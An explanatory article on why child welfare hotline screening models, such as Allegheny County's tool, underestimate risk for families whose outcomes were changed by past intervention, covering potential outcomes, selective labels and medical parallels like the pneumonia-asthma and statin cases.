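# Why Child Welfare Risk Models Underestimate Risk for Families Who Were Treated

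## How hotline reports are screened and which outcomes are recorded

Child protective services (CPS) agencies in the United States receive allegations of child abuse and neglect through telephone hotlines. Hotline staff decide which allegations to look into and which to close. To help them decide, some agencies use a predictive risk model, a statistical model fit to thousands of past cases. It scores a family using information the agency already has. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one since 2016. By April 2024, Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties were also using decision aids, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

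Child welfare risk models are fitted to records of past cases, and in many of those cases the agency's intervention changed the outcome. A family in serious trouble that got help and recovered can leave the same record as a family that was never in trouble, so the model will tend to score similar troubled families too low. The size of the error depends on which decisions an agency makes about a hotline report and what it records after each one.

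### The path of a report

Suppose a teacher phones the hotline about Sam Hale, a seven-year-old who has come to school hungry for two weeks and says nobody is home in the evenings. In federal statistics, the teacher's allegation is a "referral" and becomes a "report" only once an agency accepts it, although people ordinarily call any allegation that reaches the hotline a hotline report.

An intake worker takes down the allegation and the names of the people in the household, then either screens the report in, which opens an investigation, or screens it out, which closes it without one. Agencies screen out reports that do not concern abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency, according to the federal Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025).

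State policy sets the details of screening. In Kentucky, under the Department for Community Based Services' *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake*, workers use a structured form to tick each maltreatment criterion that the allegation meets. The report is put forward for investigation if, and only if, they tick at least one. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, an October 2026 memorandum from the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, lists two steps after this preliminary result, "consultative decisions" and then a final decision. The form also sets the deadline for a response, which is four hours for the most serious allegations.

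If the worker screens out the teacher's report, CPS takes no further action, though it may refer the matter to another community agency. If the worker screens it in, an investigator decides whether someone maltreated Sam or might do so, and whether the family needs services. The investigator records a finding on the first question. Some states send lower-risk reports down a gentler track, called "alternative response" or "family assessment", in which a caseworker asks what the family needs and makes no finding about maltreatment. Federal statistics count these reports as screened in too.

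The agency may then offer services to address the problem that brought the family to its attention or to prevent further maltreatment. Most families that CPS looks into receive none. The Children's Bureau reports that in 2023, 56.0% of children found to be victims and 19.9% of the other children received services after the response. In 2024, 880,436 children received services, according to federal data cited by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026).

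Placement, the removal of a child from home into out-of-home care, requires the agency to file a petition and a judge to rule on it. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission (2024) found that most of the 8,170 young people in out-of-home care in Kentucky in June 2024 had entered it through a report, an investigation and a petition. Nationally, about 145,000 of the roughly 3.1 million children who had a CPS response in 2023 entered foster care during that response or within 90 days of its end, though that count includes some children twice.

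### How many reports agencies screen in

In the federal fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the latest with national figures, agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 hotline reports and screened in 47.1% of them, according to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), from the blog Child Welfare Monitor, which uses the Children's Bureau's annual data. The share was 57.6% in 2017 and has fallen every year since. Agencies found 532,228 of the children they investigated or assessed to be victims of maltreatment.

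A few states do not count the reports they screen out, so the Children's Bureau estimates the total using the other states' rates. This probably explains why *The Nation's Children* (2026), by the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), gives a lower total of 4,087,496 for the same year.

Individual states are far from the average in both directions. Missouri accepted 73.4% of its 93,647 reports in 2024 (Project Milk Carton, *When Help Comes Home, Part 4*, 2026). Kentucky screened in 44,353 of 91,234 reports, or 48.6% (CWLA, *Kentucky's Children*, 2026). In the newest figures, for the year to June 2026, Virginia accepted 38.9% of 105,145 reports but formally investigated only 7.7% (All Virginia News, *About 1 in 13 Virginia CPS referrals in fiscal 2026 led to*, 2026). Most of the other accepted reports went to a family assessment, so Virginia families whose reports were "screened in" usually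 had a much lighter intervention than the term suggests.

Pennsylvania is a special case that matters here because much of the research on screening models uses Allegheny County's data. The state handles less serious neglect as "general protective services", which accounted for 176,496 reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 in the child protective category. As Child Welfare Monitor points out, the federal data leave out general protective services reports. Allegheny built its model for these reports.

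Ladd (2026) reported in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* that dozens of children in Kentucky die or nearly die every year after the state has screened out an earlier report about them. Such outcomes are rare, since the state screens out more than 46,000 reports a year, and the count alone cannot show how many of them anyone could have foreseen. Predicting them is still a large part of why agencies want a model.

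### What the model takes in and what the worker sees

A screening model uses the information the agency has at the time of the call, namely the details of the allegation and the history of everyone named in it. Allegheny's analysts began with about 800 such items from administrative records, including earlier hotline reports. The current model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

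The call screener sees the score as a number from 1 to 20 or, at the extremes, a label, without any of those items. As of April 2024, a score of 18 or more displayed "high-risk protocol" if a child under 16 lived in the home, and a score of 12 or less displayed "low-risk protocol" if every child was at least seven. The labels set the default decision to screen the report in or out, but supervisors regularly override it. The investigator never sees the score, so it can affect the finding or a later decision to remove the child only through the decision to investigate.

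### Which outcomes exist for which families

Analysts can train a model only on outcomes that someone wrote down, and the screening decision settles which outcomes there are to write down.

| Outcome | If the agency screened the report out | If the agency screened the report in |
|---|---|---|
| Re-referral (a new hotline report about the same child within a set period) | Exists | Exists |
| Finding on whether maltreatment occurred | Does not exist | Exists after an investigation, but not after an alternative response |
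| Services following the response | Does not exist | Exists |
| Placement following the investigation | Does not exist | Exists |
| Maltreatment that nobody reports | Unknown | Unknown, unless the investigator discovers it |

An outcome that does not exist is different from an outcome of "no". If the agency screens out the report about Sam, no judge will order a placement based on that report, but this is not evidence that Sam was safe at home. Sam could still enter care later, though normally only if someone called again and the agency screened in the new report.

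Re-referral is the one outcome that a database can record for every family, which makes it attractive for comparing the two groups. But the agency must link the second call to the first, and Kentucky's Legislative Research Commission lists failure to link repeated reports among the common critiques of the state's intake process. A second call is also not proof of harm. Allegheny's first model predicted both re-referral and removal, and the county later dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. More serious outcomes, however, are recorded only for families that were investigated, so an analyst who uses them has to leave out everyone else. Child Welfare Monitor also cites research in which a hotline report predicted later reports and children's developmental outcomes almost as well as a confirmed report did, so a call seems to be somewhat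 informative even when no finding follows.

States send the federal government individual records only for reports that received a response. They give at most a total for screened-out reports, so studying what happened to screened-out families requires an agency's own hotline records.

### Two possible outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians have a compact notation for this situation, which they call the potential outcomes framework. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied it to hotline screening, with re-referral within six months as the bad outcome. For the Hales, the symbols mean the following:

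- **X** is what the agency has on record when the teacher calls, such as Sam's age, the allegation and two earlier reports about the household.
- **T** is the decision. T = 1 if the agency screens the report in, and the family then counts as "treated"; T = 0 if the agency screens it out.
- **Y** is the recorded outcome. Y = 1 if a new report about Sam arrives within six months, and Y = 0 if none does.
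- **Y0** is the outcome that would follow if the agency screened the report out.
- **Y1** is the outcome that would follow if the agency screened it in.
- **pi(X)** is the propensity, the chance that the agency screens in a case with these recorded features.

Both Y0 and Y1 belong to the Hales before anyone decides anything. The decision then selects which of them goes into the database:

Y = T × Y1 + (1 − T) × Y0

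Suppose the agency screens the report in. An investigator visits, the agency arranges evening child care, and six months pass without another call. T is 1, so the second term is zero and Y = Y1 = 0. The database does not record Y0, and better record-keeping could not recover it, because the Hales cannot live through the same six months again without the visit.

The same database row (T = 1, Y = 0) could therefore describe either of two families, with nothing to show which. In one, the teacher would have had to call again if nobody had come, so Y0 = 1 and the child care prevented the second call. In the other, a parent's night shifts were about to end anyway, so Y0 = 0 and the visit did not change the outcome.

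The same holds for groups. Imagine 100 past families with the same recorded features as the Hales, of whom the agency screened in 70. The propensity pi(X) is 0.7, and the database holds Y1 for 70 families and Y0 for 30. The share of all 100 with a new report therefore combines the two outcomes in proportions set by the agency's past screening decisions. The national screen-in rate fell from 57.6% to 47.1% in seven years, so an identical group of families could well have a different mix of Y1 and Y0 today.

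### The worker's question and the one the records can answer

The screener on the phone with the teacher needs to know what is likely to happen to Sam if the agency does nothing. This is the baseline risk, E[Y0 | X], the average of Y0 among families with these features. A model fitted to the recorded outcomes of all past cases instead estimates E[Y | X], how often the bad outcome followed whatever the agency did at the time. Zhang and Coston (2026) describe the same gap in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, a study of the modelling code that AI systems write, and warn that it can misdirect screening decisions.

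The two quantities are equal when a decision has no effect on the outcome. For example, a forecaster can ignore whether people carried umbrellas on past rainy days, because umbrellas do not change the weather. But an investigation is meant to change what happens to the child.

A child welfare agency has to respond wherever there is significant suspicion that a child is in danger, and the standard practice is to look for the riskiest cases. Baseline risk is the quantity that fits this duty. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that some risk tools are instead used to find the people who would benefit most from help, those with the largest difference between Y0 and Y1. An agency that chose families this way would still need to estimate Y0 to calculate the benefit.

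### How analysts measure accuracy

A handful of measures recur in research on these models. Most of them suppose a cut-off score above which the model "flags" a family.

- **Calibration** means that the scores match real frequencies, so that among families to whom the model gives a risk of about 30%, about 30% go on to have the bad outcome.
- **Recall**, or the true positive rate, is the share of families with the bad outcome that the model flags.
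- The **false positive rate** is the share of families without the bad outcome that the model flags anyway.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged families that go on to have the bad outcome.
- **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen family with the bad outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen family without it; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

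Each of these definitions refers to "the bad outcome", so each has one version for Y and another for Y0. Suppose a model gives the Hales a risk of 60% and flags them. The database records Y = 0, so an analyst who checks the model against it will count the flag as a false positive. But if the teacher would have called again without the investigator's visit, then Y0 = 1 and the flag is a true positive for Y0.

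## How effective help makes a high-risk family look low-risk

Coston and colleagues use the term "observational model" for a model fitted to the recorded outcomes of all past cases. They note that it underestimates baseline risk for families who responded well to intervention in the past. A few lines of algebra give the exact size of the underestimate.

### The size of the error

Among past families with the same recorded features X, the recorded rate of bad outcomes is a weighted average over two groups, the screened-in families and the screened-out ones:

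E[Y | X] = pi(X) × E[Y1 | X, T = 1] + (1 − pi(X)) × E[Y0 | X, T = 0]

Baseline risk is an average over the same two groups with the same weights, but with Y0 in both terms:

E[Y0 | X] = pi(X) × E[Y0 | X, T = 1] + (1 − pi(X)) × E[Y0 | X, T = 0]

The last terms are identical, so they cancel when we subtract the second line from the first:

**E[Y | X] − E[Y0 | X] = pi(X) × E[Y1 − Y0 | X, T = 1]**

The model's error equals the share of families the agency treated multiplied by the average effect of treatment on those families. If treatment prevented bad outcomes, the effect is negative and the model underestimates baseline risk. If treatment raised the recorded rate of bad outcomes, for instance because an investigator's visits led to more calls, the model overestimates baseline risk.

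Of the 100 past families who look like the Hales on paper, the agency screened in 70. Suppose 35 of those 70 would have had a new report if nobody had investigated, but only 14 did. Of the 30 screened-out families, 9 had a new report. The recorded rate is therefore 23 in 100 (14 + 9), which is 21 percentage points below the baseline risk of 44 in 100 (35 + 9). The formula gives the same difference: 0.7 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.21.

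In this example the screened-in families were in more danger to begin with (50% against 30%), although their records looked the same. Perhaps the screeners heard something on the phone that nobody typed in. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. It causes serious problems for anyone trying to correct the model, but it does not cause the error described here. If the agency had picked its 70 families by lottery, there would have been no hidden confounding, and the model would still have underestimated the risk of any group that the investigations helped. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, a medical study, shows the same effect in simulations, where effective treatment lowers the observed outcome rate below the untreated rate even in a randomized trial.

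Hidden confounding matters at the next step, when an analyst estimates the size of the error for a particular agency. The estimate requires E[Y0 | X, T = 1], the average outcome that treated families with characteristics X would have had without treatment. No database records those outcomes.

Because the error is the product of how likely treatment was and how much it helped, it is large only when both are. The model will give roughly the right score to a kind of family that the agency nearly always investigates but rarely manages to help, or one that it could help a great deal but has seldom investigated. Good screening increases the error, because the formula uses the effect on the families the agency actually chose. The better its staff were at picking out families who would benefit, the more the model will underestimate the risk of such families.

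### Two types of family in the wrong order

Underestimating risk more for some families than for others can change the order in which a model ranks them. If the underestimate were the same for every family, the harm would be limited, because the families most at risk would still rank highest. In an invented example, an agency receives equal numbers of reports about two types of family, and its records are detailed enough to tell them apart.

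| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, if screened out | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Risk if screened in | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Past screen-in rate | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded rate of bad outcomes | 0.24 | 0.295 |
| Error of the observational model | −0.36 | −0.005 |

The recorded rate for type A is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24. For type B it is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.295. The observational model therefore ranks type A families as safer, even though they are twice as likely as type B families to come to harm if left alone.

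If the agency can screen in only one type and follows the model, it investigates type B, whose risk drops from 0.30 to 0.25, and leaves type A at 0.60. The average rate of bad outcomes is then 0.425. With the right ranking, the agency would investigate type A instead, and the average would be 0.25. With 1,000 families of each type, there would be 850 bad outcomes under the model's ranking and 500 under the right one.

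Other ways of choosing make useful comparisons:

| How the agency chooses | Share of families screened in | Average rate of bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Screen in nobody | 0% | 0.450 |
| Follow the observational model | 50% | 0.425 |
| Toss a coin for each family | 50% | 0.3375 |
| Carry on as before, without a model | 50% | 0.2675 |
| Follow the correct ranking | 50% | 0.250 |

An agency that followed this model would carry out as many investigations as before with almost no benefit, and would do worse than if it chose families by coin flip. The model is so wrong about type A because the staff were already achieving close to the best possible result.

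The numbers are deliberately extreme. Treatment cuts type A's risk by two thirds, and the order reverses only if the past screen-in rate for type A was above about 76%. At a rate of 50%, type A's recorded rate would be 0.40, which is too low but still ranks type A as higher risk. Whether a real model reverses the order therefore depends on how sharply past screeners distinguished between kinds of family and how much their decisions helped. Staff at a real agency could also override some of the model's mistakes.

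### Why more data or a better algorithm does not help

With records on 100 type A families, an analyst's estimate of their recorded rate will usually fall within about 8 percentage points of 24%. With 10,000 families, it will usually fall within 1 point. The extra records make the analyst more certain of 24%, but the baseline risk is still 60%. The gap in the formula is bias, which, unlike random error, does not shrink as the sample grows.

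A more flexible algorithm can make the problem worse. A crude model that could not tell type A from type B would give every family the same score, 0.2675, leaving the agency to choose between families at random. A better model that picks up the difference between the types predicts the recorded outcomes more accurately but worsens the agency's result from 0.3375 to 0.425. Adding data can do the same, because any item that helps predict which families the agency treated successfully also helps the model give those families lower risk scores.

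Ordinary testing against recorded outcomes will not reveal the problem either. In this example, the observational model is perfectly calibrated to the records. Its ranking has an AUC of about 0.54 against recorded outcomes, slightly better than chance, but about 0.35 against baseline outcomes, much worse than chance. An analyst who used recorded outcomes to compare it with a model that ranked the types correctly would choose the observational model.

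Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, reach the same conclusion about medical prediction models. They accept that large data sets and flexible methods may improve predictive performance, but argue that this kind of error is structural and that only causal reasoning about treatment can remove it. In their terms, if a model ignores treatment, it estimates risk "under current care", and its estimates hold only while that care continues.

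AI systems that write modelling code usually make the same mistake unless someone warns them. Zhang and Coston gave 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models a description of synthetic hotline records and asked for code to predict re-referral. When the prompt gave no hint about the effects of screening, six models tested in August 2026 wrote code to predict baseline risk in none of 169 responses, and five newer models did so in 34 of 150. Another 86 of those 150 responses included an explanation that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. When the prompt described in plain words how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses across child welfare, healthcare and employment. They evidently had the technical knowledge but needed to be told clearly what decision the predictions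 were for.

### Pneumonia and asthma in the 1990s

The best-known case of this error comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients.

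The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The researchers also tested a program that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the data because patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that took the prediction at face value would have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher. The asthma patients correspond to the type A families.

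The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not inspect the networks to see what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead, even though it had learned the same asthma pattern, because they could find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

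Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, and found the asthma pattern again. The model also assigned a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

Nobody ran an experiment to confirm this explanation. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) traces it to conversations between the computer scientists and physicians, and calls it the "likely cause". It is still convincing, because doctors have good reason to think that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and no reason to think it protects patients.

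Correcting a model by hand requires knowing whether each item should raise or lower risk. A doctor can see at once that the asthma rule is absurd, but a child welfare analyst reviewing several hundred items from administrative records will find few whose true effect is so obvious. If a model gave a lower risk to families with a past referral for drug treatment, for example, that might be because the treatment worked, because the agency watched those families closely, or because parents who accept a referral differ from parents who refuse one.

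Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. In his talk slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The same applies to child welfare. An agency should use the observational model to forecast next year's hotline calls if it plans to keep screening as it does now, but not to choose which families to investigate.

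### The "treatment paradox" in medicine today

Medical researchers call this problem the "treatment paradox", a term used in *Prediction models in obstetrics* (Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues, 2016). *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2017) applies the term to patients who start a treatment after the prediction is made. The standard example is statins, which lower cholesterol. A doctor calculates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease to decide whether to prescribe them, but many of the patients in the data behind the calculation began taking statins during their own ten years of follow-up. Van Geloven and colleagues make this criticism of QRISK3, the calculator that British family doctors use.

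Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tested PREVENT, an American calculator of cardiovascular risk, on 193,885 patients in southern California. None had heart disease or had recently taken statins at the start of the ten-year follow-up, and 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription during that time. According to the abstract, PREVENT's developers had not fully accounted for statin use during follow-up.

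PREVENT looked accurate for the patients as a whole. Among those to whom it gave a risk of between 7.5% and 10%, it predicted an average of 8.6%, and 8.1% went on to have a heart attack or stroke or to die of coronary disease. When Lee and colleagues separated the patients in this band by statin use, the observed rate was 6.1% among those who took statins and 13.5% among those who did not. These figures suggest that PREVENT would give a doctor much too low an estimate of a patient's risk without a statin.

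The true shortfall is probably smaller than those figures. Patients and doctors chose who took statins, so the two groups differed in other ways. Timing also distorts the comparison, because a patient who had a heart attack in the second year had only two years to fill a first prescription and was therefore more likely to end up in the "no statin" group. Van Geloven and colleagues warn about this effect, known as immortal time bias. Only 11.3% of the statin group had the drugs for more than 80% of the follow-up period, so statins alone are also unlikely to explain a difference of more than half.

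Still, PREVENT is in current use. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* describes a new American framework that advises statins for people whose PREVENT risk is 5% or more. The earlier framework used a cut-off of 7.5% on an older calculator. A lower cut-off can make up for estimates that are too low by a similar amount for everyone. It would not help the agency with type A and type B families, because type B families score higher than type A, so any cut-off low enough to flag type A would also flag type B.

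### When the error disappears

The formula gives zero in two situations. In the first, the agency never treated families of this kind, so pi(X) = 0 and every recorded outcome is a baseline outcome. Medical data from before a treatment was common sometimes come close to this. The older calculator in the California study, the Pooled Cohort Equations, uses data that go back to the 1990s, and it overestimated risk for the patients as a whole. But for patients in the 7.5% to 10% risk band who took no statins, it predicted 8.6% and the observed rate was 8.3%. The comparison has the weaknesses already described, but we would expect this pattern if fewer people in the older data had received preventive treatment.

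The error also disappears if treatment had no effect, on average, on the families who received it. A small effect leaves a small error, as Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) found for prostate cancer in *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*. They studied 710 men in Turin, 42.5% of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. A model that ignored the surgery underestimated the risk of metastasis, the spread of the cancer, among men who had not had surgery. But refitting the model to a simulated group in which nobody had surgery raised its AUC only from 0.83 to 0.84.

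One reason is that the data showed no clear effect of surgery on metastasis. The estimated reduction was 36%, but with only 48 metastases, the range of uncertainty included no reduction. In the simulation, more men also died of other causes when nobody had surgery, and men who died first could not develop metastases. A correction of this kind can therefore be unnecessary, but Zugna and colleagues could establish that only by estimating what would have happened without treatment.

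Even if investigations have no effect on average, a model can misestimate the baseline risk of some families. If investigations helped half the families with a given set of features and harmed the other half equally, the model would have the right baseline risk for the group. But if the model also had a data item that separated the two halves, it would underestimate the risk of the families who were helped and overestimate the risk of those who were harmed.

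## What changes when a model learns only from investigated cases

An observational model uses the records of every family reported to the hotline, but the designers of Allegheny County's tool fitted it only to investigated cases. They wanted to predict placement, which normally follows an investigation. A screened-in-only model like this still has the error that comes from treatment, and it has a second error because the families an agency investigates differ from those it screens out.

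### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Version 1 of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and consisted of two regression models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter out-of-home care within two years if the agency screened the report in. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if the agency screened it out. The call screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child on the call. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger sibling scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. The screener could not tell from the score alone whether it was an estimate for screening the report in or for screening it out.

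The designers knew that past interventions had shaped their data. In their 2017 report for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, they distinguished the risk in the records from "latent" risk, the chance of future harm if nobody acts. They wrote that to estimate latent risk, they would need data on families whom the agency had left alone after the first call. Analysts who predict hospital readmissions typically use patients who received no services after discharge, but the designers said that child protection never has such a data set. They decided instead to make each prediction conditional on the screening decision.

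Version 2 replaced Version 1 in December 2018 and kept only the placement model. Vaithianathan and colleagues began with 82,211 child-referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, each a record of one child on one report. They dropped every record in which the agency had screened the report out, which left 45,801. They used 32,224 to fit the model and 13,577 to test it.

The method was LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of the least useful data items to zero, which left 126 of 451 items. Its AUC on the test cases was 0.76, and two more flexible methods did no better. About 55% of the children with the top score of 20 entered care within two years.

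The 0.76 is more trustworthy than the 0.77 to 0.78 that the designers first reported for Version 1. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) found in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that some children in the original test data had siblings in the fitting data. Siblings often enter care together, so the test was too easy. A copy of Version 1 had an AUC of 0.74 when tested properly.

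The county dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. Families in custody disputes can attract repeated calls about the same issue, and call screeners often did not think families with high re-referral scores needed an investigation. Black children are most over-represented at the referral stage, so a model of future referrals would tend to over-represent them too. When the designers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model. Chouldechova and colleagues add that calls increased after Pennsylvania widened the duty to report abuse at the end of 2014, which was after the period the model's data covered.

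These are reasonable objections to re-referral as an outcome, but none concerns the effect of an investigation. Of the two models, only the one the county dropped predicted what happens when the agency does nothing. If the data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the outcome, the re-referral rate among screened-out families with given features equals the baseline risk for all families with those features. The placement model has no such link to baseline risk.

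The county has since moved to Version 3. An April 2024 brief from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services includes Version 3 scores from as early as July 2019 and names court-ordered removal as the only outcome the tool predicts. Version 3 is probably still in use. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the tool as current in October 2026 but gave no version number. The page says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, which is less precise than the brief's description.

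### Selective labels

Computer scientists call outcomes "selective labels" when they are recorded only if someone makes a particular decision. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain how this changes what a model estimates. A call screener wants to know how likely a child is to enter care, but a model fitted to investigated cases estimates that likelihood for children whom a screener already thought worth investigating.

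This problem was known before it was called "selective labels". A bank finds out whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them, and credit analysts use the term "reject inference" for estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. In medicine, doctors often give a definitive test only to patients who already seem ill, so they never learn how many of the others had the disease. This is called "verification bias", and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites papers on it from 1978 and 1983.

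Coston and colleagues contrast their own problem, in which every family has a recorded outcome but under different treatments, with the loan problem, in which the bank has no outcomes for the people it turned down. Unlike a loan, which is not meant to prevent default, a child welfare investigation is meant to prevent harm. Placement data have both problems because they are largely missing for screened-out families and changed by intervention for many of the rest.

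Child welfare records include some outcomes for children who were screened out, meaning that their families were not investigated. In Allegheny's data for 2010 to 2014, 5% of screened-out children entered care within two years, compared with 13% of screened-in children. But a screened-out child normally enters care only after a second call and a second screening decision, so the 5% is not the rate that would have resulted from investigating all of these families after the first call.

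Some designers argue that a model avoids the problem if it explicitly predicts what will happen after a given decision. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) makes this argument about a model that predicts whether children in care who go home will have to return to care. The model's designers used only the records of children who had gone home. This matches the prediction to the decision, because a caseworker considering a return home wants to know what will happen if the child goes. But caseworkers had presumably sent home the children they thought would be safe there, so the records may be a poor guide to the children they kept in care. A hotline model built this way would also predict risk given an investigation rather than baseline risk.

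### The two parts of the error

The error is easiest to derive for an outcome that exists under both decisions, such as re-referral. A screened-in-only model estimates E[Y | X, T = 1], which for these families is the same as E[Y1 | X, T = 1]. Subtracting baseline risk, which is still a weighted average over the screened-in and screened-out groups, and rearranging gives:

**E[Y | X, T = 1] − E[Y0 | X] = E[Y1 − Y0 | X, T = 1] + (1 − pi(X)) × (E[Y0 | X, T = 1] − E[Y0 | X, T = 0])**

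The first part is the full effect of treatment on the families who received it. In the observational model's error, this effect was multiplied by pi(X), because the data also included untreated families. The second part is selection, which is the difference in baseline risk between screened-in and screened-out families whose records look alike, multiplied by the share screened out.

In the earlier example of 100 families who look like the Hales on paper, the agency screened in 70, and investigations cut their rate of new reports from 50% to 20%. The other 30 families had a rate of 30%. The treatment part is −30 percentage points and the selection part is 0.3 × (50 − 30) = +6 points, so the screened-in-only model's estimate of 20% is 24 points below the families' baseline risk of 44%. The observational model's estimate was 23%, so in this case leaving out the screened-out families made the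 estimate slightly worse.

The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose an agency screens in half the families of some kind, and investigations cut their risk from 50% to 40%, while the other half have a risk of 30%. The model gives everyone 40%, which is the average baseline risk. This is still 10 points too low for the screened-in families and 10 points too high for the rest.

For the treated families, only the treatment part of the error remains. The 70 screened-in families like the Hales would have had a rate of 50% without an investigation, so the model's 20% is 30 points too low for them.

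If screeners had no information beyond the records, the selection part is zero and the whole treatment effect remains. A model trained only on investigated cases would then rank the earlier type B families (0.25) above type A (0.20), however rarely the agency had investigated type A.

Allegheny's figures give a rough idea of how large the error could be. The 2017 report found that 45% of screened-in children and 53% of screened-out children were reported again within two years. The overall rate was 49%, so the two groups were about equal in size. The formula also needs the rate that screened-in children would have had without an investigation. Nobody can observe that rate, so the table shows the error, in percentage points, for three assumed values.

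| Assumed rate for screened-in children without an investigation | Treatment part | Selection part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 53% | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 60% | −15 | +3.5 | −11.5 |

The model would overestimate the average baseline risk only if the unobserved rate were below 37%, which would mean that investigations had raised the re-referral rate by more than 8 points. These are averages over all children, and the error for a particular kind of family could be much larger or in the other direction.

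### How in-home services change the placement rate

The help that most affects whether a child is placed outside the home comes after the screening decision. After an investigation, the agency may open a case and offer in-home services, such as drug treatment for a parent, in the hope that the child can stay. Every family in the model's data was investigated, but only some received services.

Suppose that 40% of the investigated families of some type would see a child enter care if they received no services. The agency serves 60% of them, and services cut the risk from 0.40 to 0.15. The recorded placement rate is

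0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.25

A model fitted to these records gives this type of family a risk of 25%, 15 points below its 40% risk without services. The earlier rule still applies, with "served" in place of "treated", so the error is the share served (0.6) times the effect of services (−0.25). The model would rank this type below one with a 30% placement risk that services cannot change, even though the second type has a lower risk without services.

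The recorded rate also depends on how freely the agency offers services, which changes over time. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the agency opened a case after 39.1% of investigated referrals under Version 1, up from 34.3% in a comparable year before the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) found that an investigated child's chance of having a case opened was 8 percentage points, or about a fifth, lower in October 2019 to March 2021 than before the tool. It attributes the fall mainly to other policy changes, because the chance fell by a similar amount for the more serious reports that the county must always investigate. If the share served in the example also fell by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, the recorded placement rate would rise from 25% to 28% with no change in the families.

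Some placements happen too soon for services to have much influence. Under Version 1, about 9% of the investigated general protective services referrals led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. The model is therefore probably predicting, in part, the state of the home when the investigator arrived.

A score is misleadingly low when it depends on help that a family will get only if the agency screens the family in. Help that the family already has when the call comes in need not cause this error. In Version 1, receiving public benefits such as food assistance lowered the score for 45% of families. But a family normally keeps its food assistance whether or not the agency investigates, so the benefit's effect is part of the family's baseline risk.

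### The designers' case for predicting placement

Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for choosing placement. It is a directly observable event that they consider a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and call screeners do not decide it. If the tool predicted an outcome that its users controlled, they might confirm its predictions by acting on them. In its 2019 answers to common questions, the county adds that a judge decides on placement after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county.

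The alternatives also had problems. The 2017 report says that findings of maltreatment have little meaning for general protective services referrals. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children in the county died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call about them. Call screeners had screened out 10 of those calls.

A model that predicts placement after investigation also has a practical use. It can identify cases where an investigation would find nothing serious, at least among families similar to those the agency has investigated before. The agency has good reason to avoid these investigations, which are intrusive and can harm families. Before it adopted the tool, the agency investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of these referrals led to a placement within two years.

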